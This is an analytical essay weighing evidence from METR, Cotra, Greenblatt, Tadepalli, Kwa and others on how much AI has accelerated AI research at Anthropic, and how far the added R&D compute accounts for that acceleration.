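The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

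The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. To detect a change of pace, the analyst fits two straight lines to the scores over time and calculates

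acceleration = slope of the later line / slope of the earlier line

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

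The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

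The scores are also consistent with one unusually good model raising the level once, and progress then continuing a little faster than before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the data quite well. The newer unreleased models make it unlikely that there was only a jump.

METR's team did not all agree, and its overall judgement relied partly on evidence that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

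One of the few other public numbers comes from Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The company was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

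### What METR concluded about compute

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason Anthropic's models improved faster. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Separate figures also suggest that final training runs account for a minority of Anthropic's spending on R&D compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including reinforcement learning, which is less than a third of the compute used for Grok 3. At 25% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of that size costs about $220 million, or 5% of the $4.5 billion or more that Anthropic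 probably spent on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. The share for all final runs is higher, because the company trained several models and the largest may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is probably still less than half.

METR said it saw no significant bottleneck from experiment compute over the next twelve months. The forecast is for a company whose supply of chips is growing fast, and it does not cover what would happen if that growth stopped. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot see how much extra compute the forecast assumes.

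### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled researchers' output. Cotra (2026) works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is a METR researcher but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

First, models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms account for a share s of normal progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

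m = 1 + 1/s

The value of m is 2.5 if s is two-thirds and 3 if s is a half. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.

Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights for labour and experiment compute, so if experiment compute grows no faster than before, the labour uplift must be m squared, which is between 4 and 9.

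Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI contributed much, hiring and growth in compute made up for this. They are no longer enough at the new pace, so the uplift has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice the old rate. Cotra guesses that the uplift needed by now is about 10, but she calls this very uncertain.

The second step depends heavily on the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, prefers an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, but considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order. The table gives the labour uplift that each exponent requires, before any allowance for harder ideas:

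| Exponent for labour | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

Cotra points out that staff reports agree surprisingly well with her guess. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. It is also unclear whether they meant they were faster at all their work, as Cotra's calculation requires, or only at the tasks they now give to AI.

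Even a reliable figure of 10 would not show that compute sets no ceiling. Equal weights and the elasticity measured in US manufacturing imply a ceiling of about six times the old pace, and under those assumptions an uplift of about 11 would still make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. Progress at twice the old pace is too far below such a ceiling to show whether it exists.

### How much of the credit belongs to compute

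Cotra's figure of 4 to 9 also assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute kept to its old growth rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a sensible company would have increased it. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and each additional GPU becomes more valuable. He uses Greenblatt's formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

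If AI multiplies labour by four and the price of compute stays constant, the company does best by buying four times as much R&D compute. Labour then contributes a factor of 2.14 and compute a factor of 1.87, which together make progress four times as fast. Measured in doublings, 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. The other 20% still comes from other causes.

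If Anthropic did scale labour and compute equally, Cotra's second step also changes. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would then take only two to three times the labour, along with the same increase in compute.

Remarks by Anthropic's staff suggest that they have been running more experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes another as saying that people can "spam 10 ideas" to see what works. A third researcher is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". These researchers apparently used AI to test more ideas, which doesn't mean that they needed fewer tests for each success.

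Tadepalli admits that the price of compute probably isn't constant. A company that wants more for research has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers, and each further GPU may cost more than the last. Suppose this cost rises by a fixed percentage every time R&D compute doubles. His model then gives these results when AI quadruples labour:

| Rise in cost per doubling | Growth in R&D compute | AI's share of the gain from labour and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
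|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 2.8-fold | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 2-fold | 72% | 57% |
| 150% | 1.5-fold | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli emphasizes the last row because the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling before AI accounted for 80% of the joint gain. But his headline claim, that AI's share of the acceleration is below half, fails once the cost rises by more than about 15% per doubling. If labour and compute are complements, as the staff remarks suggest, a shortage of compute would hold research back more, and AI's share would be lower than in the table. By his figures, AI's share would then stay under 75% of the joint gain even if the cost quadrupled with each doubling.

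Anthropic's spending provides a weak test of whether extra compute explains the acceleration. Compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before, because its earlier growth had already contributed to the earlier pace. In the first half of 2026, the company's compute spending grew no faster than You's estimate of fourfold a year since 2023, and it sped up only in the third quarter. But that spending includes serving customers, and research may have received a growing share. METR saw no shortage of experiment compute, which could be true whether or not research's share grew.

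Tadepalli also answers two objections. The first is that Anthropic may have been slow to move compute into research. He replies that AI could account for 80% of the joint gain only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and he would be "shocked" if a leading company paid so little attention to its main resource. The second is that labour may matter much more than its exponent of 0.55 implies. He replies that Epoch AI's estimates of what companies spend on compute and staff suggest a lower exponent.

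Tadepalli charitably suggests that METR got 80% because it credited AI with the effects of the extra compute, which became useful only once AI had made ideas easy to try. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but for different purposes. Without its AI systems, Anthropic would have little use for the extra GPUs and would lose the whole 80%. If it kept its AI systems but could not add GPUs, it would lose only the 36% that came from compute, so Tadepalli's count is the useful one for estimating progress with a fixed supply of chips. By his shares, AI alone would have made progress about 1.36 times as fast (2^0.44), compared with 1.74 times for AI and compute together (2^0.8).

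### Eight times as much code

The growth in Anthropic's code gives another estimate of labour uplift, independent of benchmarks. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much this had raised researchers' total output, in an analysis with which some of his colleagues disagree. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a Cobb–Douglas function gives

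researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The result depends little on whether code and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers would spend less of their time coding once AI had sped it up. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that AI had made coding about 23 times as fast. The time saved would go to other work, and the uplift would be 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, researchers would spend more of their time coding, AI would have made it only 4.8 times as fast, and the uplift would be 2.91.

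The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines for the same purpose: in an earlier METR trial, developers with AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines, though that figure is very uncertain. Correcting for this as well lowers the uplift estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. Some of the new code is also barely useful, such as tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. After considering all this, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5.

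Greenblatt's guess in April was much lower, at 1.55 times. He thought the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff survey very unlikely if it meant that everyone worked as though they had four hours for every actual hour. He noted that AI can do a large share of the work, or make a current task four times as fast, without speeding up the whole job nearly as much. People can even report a speedup when AI has made them slower. In METR's trial in early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

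Greenblatt assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress. With experiment compute held fixed, his formula turns each labour uplift into a speed-up:

| Labour uplift | Algorithms | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt, April) | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 (Kwa, July) | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 12 (Slack polls, October) | 3.9 | 2.9 |

METR's estimate of about 2 falls between the last two rows. The table mixes months and models, and all its speed-ups would be lower if it accounted for ideas becoming harder to find. Still, it suggests that Anthropic was too cautious in April, when it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the fourfold uplift its staff had reported. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace takes an uplift of only about 5.3.

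Compute was also growing over the same period. Kwa assumes it triples every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research effort by about 1.6 (3^0.45). A year of compute growth therefore contributes about as much as the entire labour uplift in Kwa's central estimate. If compute grew eightfold over two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, and compute would account for slightly more than half of that gain, measured in doublings.

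Code output may be growing faster than the compute available to test it. It rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, a 3.2-fold increase in half a year. If compute spending grew fourfold a year, it would have doubled in that time, so spending per line of code would have fallen by more than a third even if the number of contributors stayed the same. Lines of code are not experiments, and some of the code was for products, but the trend is consistent with the researcher's complaint about being limited by compute.

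Running more tests also doesn't imply better judgement. A commenter on Kwa's analysis said that AI let their team test more product ideas at lower cost, but that about the same share turned out to be good. If research at Anthropic is similar, AI has increased the number of experiments but not the share that succeed.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, meaning a model's loss before any reinforcement learning, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two lines to the record, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

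Loss also falls when a company trains a larger model or uses more text, so a sevenfold change in slope does not mean seven times as much research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that scaling up in this way largely explains the change. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in about March 2026, it applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute it had been unable to use before. If so, most of the experiments behind the drop in loss date from 2024 and 2025, when AI could do much less of the research.

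The usual capability indices show no comparable break. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, and pretraining loss does not measure that skill (reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

Loss also doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that takes many experiments. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and made the same point about loss.

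Neither curve can show how many experiments the improvements took, because ten well-chosen tests could produce the same drop as ten thousand routine ones. Outsiders could tell these cases apart only if OpenAI or Anthropic published the number and size of its experiments over time, or at least its R&D compute. The compute shares that Anthropic published in September cover only one week in July, so they cannot show a trend.

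### How the AI Futures Project treats compute

These results have already changed forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence was an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company.

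In the project's forecasting model, experiment compute limits how much additional labour speeds up progress but does not block progress altogether. Greenblatt describes his own formula as a simplified version of this model with somewhat different constants. In April, he understood the model to require a labour uplift of about 8 to double the pace of progress, compared with 5.3 in his formula. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, as he assumes, an uplift of 8 implies a labour exponent of about 0.44, which means the model gives compute slightly more weight than labour.

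A forecast that extrapolates from Anthropic's recent progress includes whatever part of that progress came from additional chips. Using Tadepalli's shares, that part is nearly half of the effect METR credits to AI, and it would disappear from the forecast if R&D compute stopped growing. Tadepalli therefore argues that the AI Futures Project's proposed caps on R&D and training compute would slow progress more than METR's 80% suggests.
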